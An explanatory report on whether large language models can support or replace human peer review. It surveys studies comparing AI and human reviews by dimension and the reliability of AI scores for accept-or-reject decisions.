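# Using Large Language Models to Support Human Peer Review Without Replacing It

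## What peer review asks for and where an LLM could enter

In peer review, researchers assess one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. The reviewers are experts in the field, usually unpaid, and an editor or conference committee uses their reports to decide what to publish. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can now read a paper and write such a report in minutes. Many researchers think LLMs should help with parts of reviewing but leave people to judge the papers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a review is for and how well human reviewers already do the job.

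### From submission to decision

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest AI conferences. Computer science papers often appear in their final form at conferences, where reviewers read the full text and acceptance can carry as much prestige as a journal publication. Under ICML's 2026 reviewer instructions, the process runs from late January to the end of April. Reviewers state their expertise and "bid" on papers they would like to read, then have four weeks to write their reviews. The authors respond in writing, the reviewer may follow up, and the authors may reply once more, each time in at most 5,000 characters. The reviewers also discuss the paper with its area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision.

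The area chair explains that recommendation in a short text called a meta-review. Senior area chairs oversee the area chairs and keep decisions consistent, while the program chairs run the selection process and set its rules. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The conference accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. Some reviewers had little choice about serving, since ICML requires qualified authors to review if they submit papers.

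A journal has no common deadline and a much flatter hierarchy than a conference. Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* describes the usual process. An editor decides whether a manuscript deserves review, normally obtains reports from at least two experts, and then makes the decision. The editor need not follow the reviewers' recommendations, and one reviewer's concern can be enough for rejection. Authors receive the reports with the decision and may get the chance to revise. Conferences leave less room for revision. ICML's *Review Form* for 2022 told reviewers not to expect extensive new experiments during the author response, because nobody would have time to run them or reassess the paper.

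### Advising authors and deciding what to accept

A review advises the authors on how to improve the paper and helps someone decide whether to accept it. In its 2022 review form, ICML told reviewers to write for both the authors and the "meta-reviewer" (the area chair's title that year). Springer says in *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* that the primary purpose of a review is to inform the editor's decision, and that reports should also help authors revise.

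A single sentence in a review often both advises the authors and informs the area chair's decision. If a reviewer writes that an experiment lacks a comparison with the best existing method, the authors can run the comparison or explain why it isn't relevant. The area chair has the harder task of judging whether the gap is serious enough to reject the paper. A review that lists twenty correct remarks in no particular order might give the authors excellent advice without helping the area chair much with that judgment.

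Conferences also choose how much deciding to ask of their reviewers. In 2022, ICML generally left the accept-or-reject recommendation to the meta-reviewer. By 2026, it asked every reviewer for an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

### What reviewers assess

ICML's 2026 form has reviewers rate each paper on four review dimensions, the aspects on which they assess it.

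| Dimension | What the reviewer asks | A criticism a reviewer might make |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Do the proofs or experiments support the claims? | "The reported gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs." |
| Presentation (clarity) | Can an expert follow the paper, and see how it relates to earlier work? | "The algorithm uses a quantity that the paper never defines." |
| Significance | Does the problem matter, and will others build on the result? | "The method saves 1% of the cost of a step that hardly anyone finds slow." |
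| Originality (novelty) | Does the paper offer a new method or insight? | "An earlier paper proved this theorem under weaker assumptions." |

ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness and significance separately, since a correct paper may contribute very little. Journals ask for much the same, with extra questions on statistics, data and references.

The dimensions differ in how reviewers could settle a disagreement. Whether a proof has a gap is a matter of fact, but how interesting a result is depends partly on the reader. Judging originality requires knowing papers other than the one under review.

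Researchers who study reviews often work with units smaller than a dimension. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the review item, a single criticism of one specific aspect of a paper. The human reviews it sampled, which covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, contained 8.8 items on average, and the longest had 72. In one item, the reviewer asked for a simulation paper's method to be compared with an established alternative. Splitting reviews into items lets researchers check whether each criticism is correct, which they can't do with an overall score.

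### More papers than reviewers can handle

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, an increase of 277%. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that submissions to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same years. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice the previous year's number, and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people.

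The largest figures come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, count 40,458 reviewed papers for the 2027 conference, against 4,833 for 2023. Those papers had received 125,048 reviews by early November 2026. At an assumed three hours per review, the first round of this one conference took about 188 working years. The average paper had 3.09 reviews, down from around four in earlier years. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker note that their data do not test whether AI writing tools caused the increase in papers.

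The shortage of reviewers leaves journals with many refused invitations. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites a study of five Elsevier journals, where the share of invitations that reviewers accepted fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017.

### How consistent human reviewers are

Any claim about how well an LLM reviews papers needs a human baseline, and that baseline is rather low. The best evidence comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in which program chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees.

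Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. Of the 166 papers that completed it, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the 2021 repeat, which covered 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

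The two committees in that experiment rejected about half of each other's picks. At the same acceptance rate, committees choosing at random would have rejected about 77%, so the real committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Many of the papers they disagreed on were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found something the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper.

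Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality that reviewers of paper *i* agree on, *b*ⱼ is reviewer *j*'s general harshness or generosity, and *e*ᵢⱼ is reviewer *j*'s personal opinion of paper *i*. When the model was fitted to about 6,000 scores, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for harshness, half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers did not share. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no detectable relation to their citation counts, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process identified poor papers well but was poor at identifying good ones.

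Peer review may have become less consistent since. Using a simulation fitted to ICLR's first-round ratings, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that a rerun with new reviewers would accept 56% of the papers accepted for the 2023 conference and 47% of those accepted for 2027. They attribute most of the latest year's loss in selection quality to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

Journal reviewers do no better. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an average agreement between reviewers of about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none.

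An LLM that often disagrees with human verdicts might therefore be bad at reviewing, or the verdicts might just be noisy. Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the decisions were good. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, whose decisions would always match but be worthless.

### The GPT-4 study and the view it supported

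The empirical case for using LLMs to supplement peer review began with a study of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the model the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments) of each paper. This covered all of a typical ICLR paper and a little over half of an average paper from the *Nature* journals. GPT-4, which could not see figures, commented in a single pass on significance and novelty, gave reasons to accept and to reject, and suggested improvements.

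The researchers then split human and machine reviews into separate criticisms, again using GPT-4, and matched those that made the same point. They measured overlap as the share of the model's criticisms that a given human reviewer had also raised. The overlap was 30.9% for 3,096 papers in *Nature* journals and 39.2% for 1,709 ICLR papers. Between two human reviewers, it was 28.6% and 35.3%, respectively. To test whether the model was just making remarks that fit any paper, the team compared its comments with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and field. The overlap dropped to 0.43%.

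GPT-4 agreed with a reviewer about as often as another reviewer would, a modest standard given how often reviewers disagreed in the NeurIPS experiments. It commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as human reviewers did. Human reviewers commented on novelty 10.69 times as often as GPT-4 and were 6.71 times as likely to ask for ablation experiments, which remove one component of a method to see what it contributes.

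The team also surveyed 308 researchers who had volunteered to receive GPT-4's comments on their own papers, and 57.4% found the comments helpful or very helpful. Although 82.4% found them more beneficial than at least some human reviews, about half of that group ranked them below many human reviews. The volunteers probably liked the idea to begin with. Several complained that the model offered no deep critique of a method's design.

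Liang and colleagues concluded that human and LLM feedback complement each other, and that expert review should remain the foundation. Their case for keeping people in charge rested on GPT-4's uneven coverage and on authors' complaints about its feedback. The study did not test how well GPT-4 would choose papers for a conference, or establish whether the criticisms that no human had raised were right.

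Later studies with newer models reached similar conclusions. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call LLMs "calibrated assistants rather than judges". Kim, Yoon and colleagues describe AI reviewers as complements to human ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) support using LLMs for extra critique but caution against treating their scores as interchangeable with human judgments.

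### The argument in four premises

People who say LLMs should supplement human peer review, not replace it, seldom set out their reasons in order. Those reasons amount to four claims, each of which could turn out false.

1. **Performance varies by dimension.** GPT-4's near-silence on novelty was an early example. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites benchmark evidence that no single system consistently matches a balanced human baseline across tasks such as assessing novelty and identifying flaws. Of the four claims this one is the most exposed to progress, since a new model can close a gap. Human reviewers are uneven too, so the claim has force only where the LLM is weak and the people are not.

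2. **Errors in a final judgment cost more than errors in advice.** An author can ignore a mistaken comment, or rebut it. A mistaken rejection can cost months, and publication decisions feed into hiring and grants. But human committees make such mistakes all the time, so the asymmetry favours them only if they err less, or err less harmfully. There is some reason to think they might do the latter. As Cortes and Lawrence note, variation between decision-makers can keep one type of paper from losing out every time. A single model judging every submission could repeat the same mistake across a whole field.

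3. **A human can verify advice cheaply enough.** Looking up a reference that may not exist takes a minute. Confirming that a proof fails at its fourth step could take an afternoon, and ICML describes checking whether a paper substantiates its claims as often the most time-consuming part of reviewing. If verification costs as much as reviewing, the LLM has saved nobody any time. If people skip it, the machine is deciding in practice, whoever signs the report.

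4. **Someone must answer for the decision.** In ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, the editor is ultimately responsible for everything a journal publishes. ICML likewise holds reviewers fully responsible for their reviews, whatever AI tools they use. No accuracy score can refute this claim, because it concerns who owes authors an explanation. It also proves less than people sometimes suppose. Program chairs could answer publicly for an automated rule without reading a single paper, so the claim demands a responsible person and leaves open how much that person must read.

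Together, the claims favour using LLMs for advice and leaving the decision to people. Being able to check that advice easily seems to matter most, because otherwise people have no good way to tell sound advice from plausible nonsense.

### Four places an LLM can enter

An AI reviewer is an LLM-based system that writes a full review. If its score or recommendation determines whether a paper is accepted, with no human assessment, it is a standalone judge. An LLM that is not a standalone judge can enter the process in four places, which differ in who receives its output and who can catch its mistakes.

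- **Checking the paper.** A narrow check answers one limited question, such as whether every cited work exists. Authors can run it before submitting, or a venue can run it on everything it receives. The idea is older than LLMs: Porsdam Mann and colleagues trace it back to plagiarism detectors of the late 1990s and to Statcheck, a program that finds errors in reported statistics.

- **Adding a review.** The venue places a labelled AI review beside the human ones, as AAAI did for its 2026 conference. Authors and area chairs both read it, and it may touch on every dimension at once, so there is more to verify than with a narrow check.

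- **Commenting on a human's draft.** The LLM reads a review before the reviewer submits it and suggests changes, for instance that a vague complaint should name the experiment it concerns. The reviewer decides whether to revise. ICLR tried this in 2025, and *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* (2026) argues for this kind of feedback over having LLMs write the reviews.

- **Assisting the reviewer.** A reviewer consults an LLM while working, perhaps to understand an unfamiliar proof or to polish the wording. The venue can set rules, as ICML did in 2026 when it compared a ban with limited permission in a randomized experiment, but it normally sees only the finished review and has to infer what the LLM contributed.

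## Which parts of a review AI does well and which it does badly

To judge which parts of a review AI does well or badly, researchers need a way to compare its reviews with human ones. Many have checked whether the two reviews lead to the same score, or asked people which review they prefer. These methods are easy but can mislead. The most informative evidence so far has come from rating every criticism separately, which takes far more work.

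### How researchers compare reviews

Judging an AI reviewer by how closely its scores match human scores assumes that the human scores are right, but the NeurIPS experiments showed how noisy those scores are. A match is also weak evidence that the AI's review is good. Suppose a human gives a paper 3 out of 6 because a proof fails, and an AI reviewer gives it 3 because it overlooked a table and wrongly reports that an experiment is missing. Only the human's review is useful to the authors.

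Asking people what they think of a review gets closer to its content. AAAI did this in 2026, when it surveyed authors and reviewers about its AI reviews. But people also reward qualities unrelated to content. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) showed this for length in a randomized experiment at NeurIPS 2022.

Researchers took ten reviews of ten papers and made each one longer without adding information. They copied the paper's abstract into the review, repeated the summary under other headings, and wrote out the form's multiple-choice answers as text. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They recruited 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers who had not handled the papers, and randomly assigned each of them to see either the original or the padded version of one review.

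Goldberg and colleagues report in a later summary that the original reviews averaged 3.73 on a seven-point quality scale and the padded ones 4.29. Padding also raised scores on five-point scales for coverage (by 0.83 points), constructiveness (0.37), substantiation (0.31) and understanding of the paper (0.25). Even the meta-reviewers scored the padded versions 0.39 points higher overall.

Authors tend to favor reviews that recommend accepting their paper. When Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews that outsiders had rated about equally, authors gave an average of 4.65 to reviews that recommended acceptance and 3.24 to reviews that recommended rejection. LLMs easily produce long text and often score papers generously, so authors surveyed about LLM reviews could overrate them for both reasons.

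Raters who judge each criticism separately have the narrower task of deciding whether it is true of the paper and whether it matters. Length can still impress them, but they have something definite to check. However, this method can't count flaws that no reviewer raised.

### The study of *Nature*-family papers

Kim and colleagues, whose study of *Nature* and its sister journals introduced the review item above, applied this method on a large scale in May 2026. They recruited 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 items from reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield.

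The human items came from the journals' official first-round reviews. The AI items came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each running as an agent that could open files, run code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the agents couldn't find the published paper or its real reviews. Each agent received the pre-review manuscript, with any supplementary files, figures and code. It could raise at most five items and had to support each with quotations.

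The scientists put each item through a cascade of three questions:

1. **Correctness.** Does the problem exist in the paper, and does the item state it clearly?
2. **Significance.** If the item is correct, how much does it matter? A 2 means that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, a 1 covers things like typos, and a 0 means the review would be better without the item.
3. **Evidence.** If the item scored at least 1, does the evidence it offers support the point?

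Kim and colleagues call an item "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has sufficient evidence. Significance here means the weight of the criticism, whereas on ICML's form it means the importance of the paper.

One of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper from LHCb, a particle physics experiment at CERN, shows how the cascade works. The physicists had fitted a curve to their data and fixed some of its parameters using simulations. GPT-5.2 quoted the relevant passage and objected that the paper did not list the fixed values or describe the fit fully enough for an outsider to reproduce the measurement.

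The expert confirmed that the paper leaves this information out, so the item passes the first question. It fails the second because the expert called the comment irrelevant for this paper. CERN's collaborations keep such material internally and share it only in exceptional cases. The third question therefore doesn't apply, however apt the quotation is. A simple true-or-false check would have counted this item as a success.

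For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst of the human reviews. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
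| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones tended to matter more. Despite its extra errors, GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the top-rated human in fully positive items, and this lead is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on that measure, and all three scored well above the lowest-rated human.

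These results are impressive, but the AI reviews stopped at five items and the human reviews did not, so a high share of good items did not mean a large number of them. Across the whole study, the scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to items from top-rated humans and 259 to items from GPT-5.2. An author who wanted to hear about every serious problem would still have learned more from the best human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to match or exceed the best human's in 48.6% of cases, compared with a little over 30% for each of the other two models.

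The significance scores also depend on the rater. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the items, and they agreed on correctness for 85.8% but on significance for only 59.9%. The AI reviewers may also have scored higher because their items came with quotations and commentary, while a human item might be a sentence or two. In the NeurIPS experiment, padding alone had raised the scores for substantiation. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show how well an AI reviewer recognises a paper that should be rejected.

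The comparison with the lowest-rated human is harder to dismiss. That person reviewed for a *Nature*-family journal, and the authors had to answer the criticisms. On average, any of the three AI reviewers would have given the authors a larger share of useful points.

### How much AI reviewers repeat one another

Journals ask several people to review a paper partly because each will notice different things. To find out whether AI reviewers also notice different things, Kim and colleagues compared items from different reviews of the same paper. They counted two items as similar if both made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. If one reviewer said that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another said that its colours are hard to distinguish, the items would not count as similar. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the 65,704 pairs, after it agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a test set.

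When points from two reviews were paired, one from each, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, against about 3% of the pairs from two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, and shorter reviews have fewer possible pairs. If two eight-point reviews share two points, 2 of the 64 possible pairs match, or 3%. If two four-point reviews share one point, 1 of the 16 pairs matches, or 6%. The reviewers share a quarter of their points in both cases, but the percentage of matching pairs doubles. Length might therefore explain a twofold gap, but the actual gap is at least sixfold.

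A single AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made, and a second human made 26%. Adding one AI reviewer to a panel therefore seems to reduce the diversity of its criticisms only slightly. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the things that a human had commented on, but made only 46.3% of the human's criticisms. If a journal replaced three human reviewers with these three models, its authors would lose about half of the criticisms they now receive.

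About 26% of the AI items matched nothing in any human review. The scientists rated 82% of these items correct, about the same share as for the other AI items, but rated somewhat fewer of them highly significant. Human reviewers may have left some of them out because they mattered less.

### What the scientists praised and complained about

The scientists also named a specific strength or weakness of an AI reviewer in 392 of their optional comments. Kim and colleagues trace most of the incorrect items to three failures.

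The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer did not know the norms of the subfield, as in the LHCb example. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. In 37 cases, the AI reviewer said that something was missing when the paper contained it. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known tendency of climate models to underestimate fine particles, but the manuscript had an equation and several lines of text on this correction. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the agents' limited working memory. When an agent has read more files than it can hold at once, it replaces them with a summary and loses details.

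AI reviewers can exaggerate minor problems and still score higher than humans for significance, because the significance score is an average. An agent limited to five items will tend to choose ones that look important, and most of them are. The rest are trivial, but readers see no obvious sign of that.

Most of the praise was for laborious checking. Statistical and methodological rigour drew 45 comments, reading the submitted code 28, technical depth 27, and catching contradictions between sections 15. When reviewing a paper on using neural networks to calculate quantum wavefunctions, GPT-5.2 compared the central formula with the algorithm and code. The formula multiplied two different determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, but the algorithm seemed to multiply two identical ones, so readers could not tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer had noticed this.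 The expert was impressed, and admitted that they do not regularly read code because it takes too long.

These AI reviewers did best when the answer was in the files but took patience to find. They did worst when a reviewer needed to know what specialists consider normal, which authors rarely write down. Both kinds of task can fall under the same dimension on a review form. For example, an AI reviewer can be better than most people at finding a gap in a paper's methods but worse at knowing whether researchers in the field would care about it.

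### PRISM: one score for each dimension

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) takes a more automated approach. Its benchmark covers 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, with reviews by humans and by five AI reviewers. *Beyond Human-Likeness* cites this benchmark as evidence that AI reviewers are uneven. A small LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labels the contents of each review, and formulas turn the labels into scores between 0 and 1.

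Depth of analysis measures whether a reviewer backs up what they say. The LLM splits the review into claims and premises, where a premise is a reason offered for a claim. It grades each premise 0 if it is vague, 1 if it points to something in the paper and 2 if it points to outside work. With *R* as the share of statements that are premises and *S* as their average grade divided by 2, the score is:

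depth = 2*RS* / (*R* + *S*)

A review with one claim and three premises, graded 0, 1 and 2, has *R* = 0.75 and *S* = 0.5, which gives a depth of 0.6. This kind of average stays low if either number is low, so a reviewer can't make up for weak reasons by giving many of them.

For novelty, the LLM picks out every statement about whether the paper is new. PRISM searches an academic database for related earlier papers, and the LLM rates how well each one supports the statement, from −2 to +2. PRISM averages these ratings, giving more weight to the more relevant papers, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

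To measure how well reviewers find flaws, PRISM pools every problem that a human or AI reviewer raised and the LLM confirmed against the paper. It calls a flaw critical if fixing it would take new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims, and minor if rewriting would be enough. Each reviewer's score is the share of the pool they found. Constructiveness is the average of five marks for every comment, based on whether it is actionable, specific, justified and polite, and whether it suggests a solution.

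| Reviewer | Depth | Novelty | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| DeepReview | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| SEA | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| TreeReview | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

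The systems have different strengths and weaknesses. Reviewer2 found far more flaws than the human reviewers at all five conferences in the benchmark, but supported its statements less well. DeepReview came close to the humans on depth and critical flaws and beat them on constructiveness, largely because it proposed solutions more often. In TreeReview's reviews, 24% of the arguments were about clarity, twice the human share. PRISM also measures whether reviewers put serious flaws before minor ones, but all the reviewers scored about 0.97, so this measure doesn't distinguish between them.

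The flaw results deserve some caution, because the same small LLM judges which flaws are real. Phan and colleagues report that all the invented flaws were minor. But they instructed the LLM to assign a severity only to flaws it considered valid, so this finding may be a product of the method. Invented flaws were also much more common in some systems than others, making up about 3% of the flaws raised by Reviewer2 and 18% of those raised by CycleReviewer.

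A deeper problem with the novelty score is that it measures whether a reviewer's statements resemble something in the literature, so a reviewer can score well while being wrong. In Phan and colleagues' worked example, one reviewer calls a paper's idea novel, another calls it incremental, and both statements get the same score. Some of the support for "novel" comes from an earlier paper that proposes a novel framework of its own, which is not evidence that the paper under review is new. Phan and colleagues warn that the score does not certify a paper's novelty.

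PRISM probably also understates what AI reviewers could do by 2026. Four of the five systems ran on small open models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and none could process a paper's figures. The benchmark shows that these systems had uneven abilities, but not that every AI reviewer must have them.

### Why novelty remains a weak point

AI reviewers can also fail to question a paper's novelty. GPT-4 rarely commented on novelty in the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, and *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in eight later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

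The researchers took 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024 and extracted the main strengths and weaknesses from the meta-reviews, with details from the individual reviews. An LLM labelled each point by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by its aspect (validity, novelty, clarity or impact). They then compared these labels with those for the models' reviews using F1, which is 1 when the model and the experts raise exactly the same kinds of point and falls if the model misses some or adds others.

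DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini scored 0.12 on weaknesses in novelty, and the largest Llama model scored 0.01. All three scored 0.66 on strengths in novelty. The models readily listed novelty as a strength but hardly ever as a weakness. All three scored 0.95 on weaknesses in validity, but nearly every rejected paper probably draws some complaint about validity, so a model could score well just by always making one. Shin and colleagues did not check whether the models' points were correct or matched the experts' specific criticisms.

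This seems to conflict with PRISM, where the AI reviewers did about as well as humans on novelty. But PRISM scores the statements a reviewer makes, while *Mind the Blind Spots* looks at which criticisms are missing. A reviewer who praises every paper's originality could do well in PRISM and very badly in *Mind the Blind Spots*. SEA, which had PRISM's highest novelty score, endorsed the paper's novelty in 79% of its statements on the subject, compared with 59% for humans.

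The models in *Mind the Blind Spots* worked only from the text of the submission, and an agent that can search the literature might judge novelty much better. Kim and colleagues gave their agents web search but did not report results for novelty separately, so their study does not show whether search helps with this.

### What kinds of criticism an LLM makes

The most recent of these studies, *Beyond Human-Likeness* (September 2026), examines what the criticisms in a review are for. It compares 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 with reviews of the same papers by Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. An LLM sorted every weakness and question into categories taken mostly from education research.

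Human reviewers criticized a paper's ideas, assumptions, contribution or limitations in 45% of their criticisms, compared with 38% of Gemma's, which focused more on procedure. Gemma more often explained why an observation counted as a weakness. Its questions were 13.5 percentage points more likely to connect several parts of a paper, but 5.9 points less likely to point the authors towards a specific improvement.

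The researchers tried improving the prompt on 600 of the papers, telling Gemma to consider the importance of the problem, the match between claims and evidence, and other concerns of expert reviewers. The share of higher-level criticisms rose from 38% to 41%, still below the human share of 45%. Gemma's score for how fully it argued its points rose from 1.77 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.58 for humans. The share of questions that guided revision fell from 36% to 31%. The new prompt made the reviews sound more like an expert's but did not bring their priorities much closer to those of an expert. Many readers would probably still consider the reviews improved, given how NeurIPS reviewers responded to padding.

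The categories are rather subjective, and in the main analysis Gemma both wrote the reviews and sorted the points into categories. In a check of 300 points, its labels agreed only moderately with a human's, and least well on whether a criticism gave reasons. Most of the main differences remained when Qwen3-32B, another open model, did either the reviewing or the sorting. It is unknown whether they hold for stronger models.

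AI reviewers can be designed to give authors guidance. DeepReview, which was trained specifically for reviewing, scored high for constructiveness in PRISM and suggested solutions more often than people did. Some of the differences between human and AI reviews therefore come from design choices.

### Results by dimension

The table groups these findings by the four dimensions of ICML's review form and adds a row for advice to authors. The dates are those of the studies.

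| Dimension | Where AI did well | Where AI did badly | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Statistics, code, serious flaws that humans missed | More incorrect criticisms than the best human; missed material in long submissions | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro (Kim and colleagues, May 2026); Reviewer2 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (Phan and colleagues, May 2026) |
| Presentation | Contradictions between sections; minor flaws | One system spent too much of its review on clarity | The same three agents; Reviewer2 and TreeReview on Qwen models (May 2026) |
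| Significance | Little direct evidence | Fewer criticisms of a paper's ideas and contribution | Gemma3-27B (*Beyond Human-Likeness*, September 2026) |
| Originality | Statements about novelty resembled the literature about as often as humans' did | Rarely criticised a lack of novelty | PRISM's five systems (May 2026); eight models including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (Shin and colleagues, 2025) |
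| Advice to authors | Suggested solutions | Fewer questions that guided revision | DeepReview, 14 billion parameters (May 2026); Gemma3-27B (September 2026) |

Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the table, so the negative results are the most likely to be out of date. This is especially true of the finding that models neglect novelty, which comes from models of 2024 and early 2025 that had no access to the literature. Agents should also make fewer false claims that something is missing as they learn to handle more text at once. Their ignorance of a subfield's unwritten norms might last longer, because more memory and better search don't obviously help with it. PRISM's positive results are more likely to hold, because if a 14-billion-parameter model could find more critical flaws than human reviewers, a stronger one presumably can too.

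There is one direct test of whether newer versions do better. Kim and colleagues turned 78 of their papers into an automatic benchmark, in which an LLM rates items in place of the scientists. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 39.0% of the humans' fully positive criticisms, hardly more than the 38.4% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 recovered 26.6%, down from 32.3% for GPT-5.2, but its recovery rose to 42.3% when it could raise up to fifteen items instead of five.

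The benchmark is less reliable for assessing the quality of the AI items. Its automatic judge rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's items fully positive, whereas the scientists gave that rating to 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53.4% and 50.2%. Because the judge overrates one model much more than the other, its ratings can't show which reviews better, so finding out how good the latest models are will probably again require scientists to read their criticisms.

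## Whether an AI reviewer can judge papers alone

An AI reviewer can make good criticisms and still be a poor judge. To judge papers alone, it must turn its criticisms into verdicts that are comparable across thousands of papers. Most researchers who have studied this think LLMs can't yet do it reliably. Much of their evidence comes from comparing LLM scores with human scores, even though the human scores are noisy.

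### Scores for rejected, poster and oral papers

In August 2026, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested three leading models on papers from ICLR, which presents most accepted papers as posters and a select few as talks, called orals. They picked 100 oral, 100 poster and 100 rejected papers on similar topics and removed any sign of the decisions from the files. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed all 300 papers with the same instructions and no web access. The table gives the median ratings on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10.

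| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, by margins too large to be due to chance. None of them reliably rated orals above posters, although the human reviewers did. The models also never used the ends of the scale, 0 and 10.

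The comparison favored the human ratings. They helped determine ICLR's decisions, so they would tend to match even bad decisions. Each human figure also averages several reviewers' ratings, which evens out individual quirks, while each model rated a paper only once. The models' failure to distinguish posters from orals may not matter much, since human scores of accepted NeurIPS papers did not predict later citations.

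The line between rejection and acceptance matters more. Gemini gave an 8, its most common rating for accepted papers, to 16 of the 100 rejected papers. ICLR rejected 8,366 papers in the full dataset. If Gemini gave an 8 to the same share of those, a conference that accepted every paper rated 8 would accept about 1,300 that ICLR rejected. Judging by the NeurIPS experiments, a second human committee would accept some of them too.

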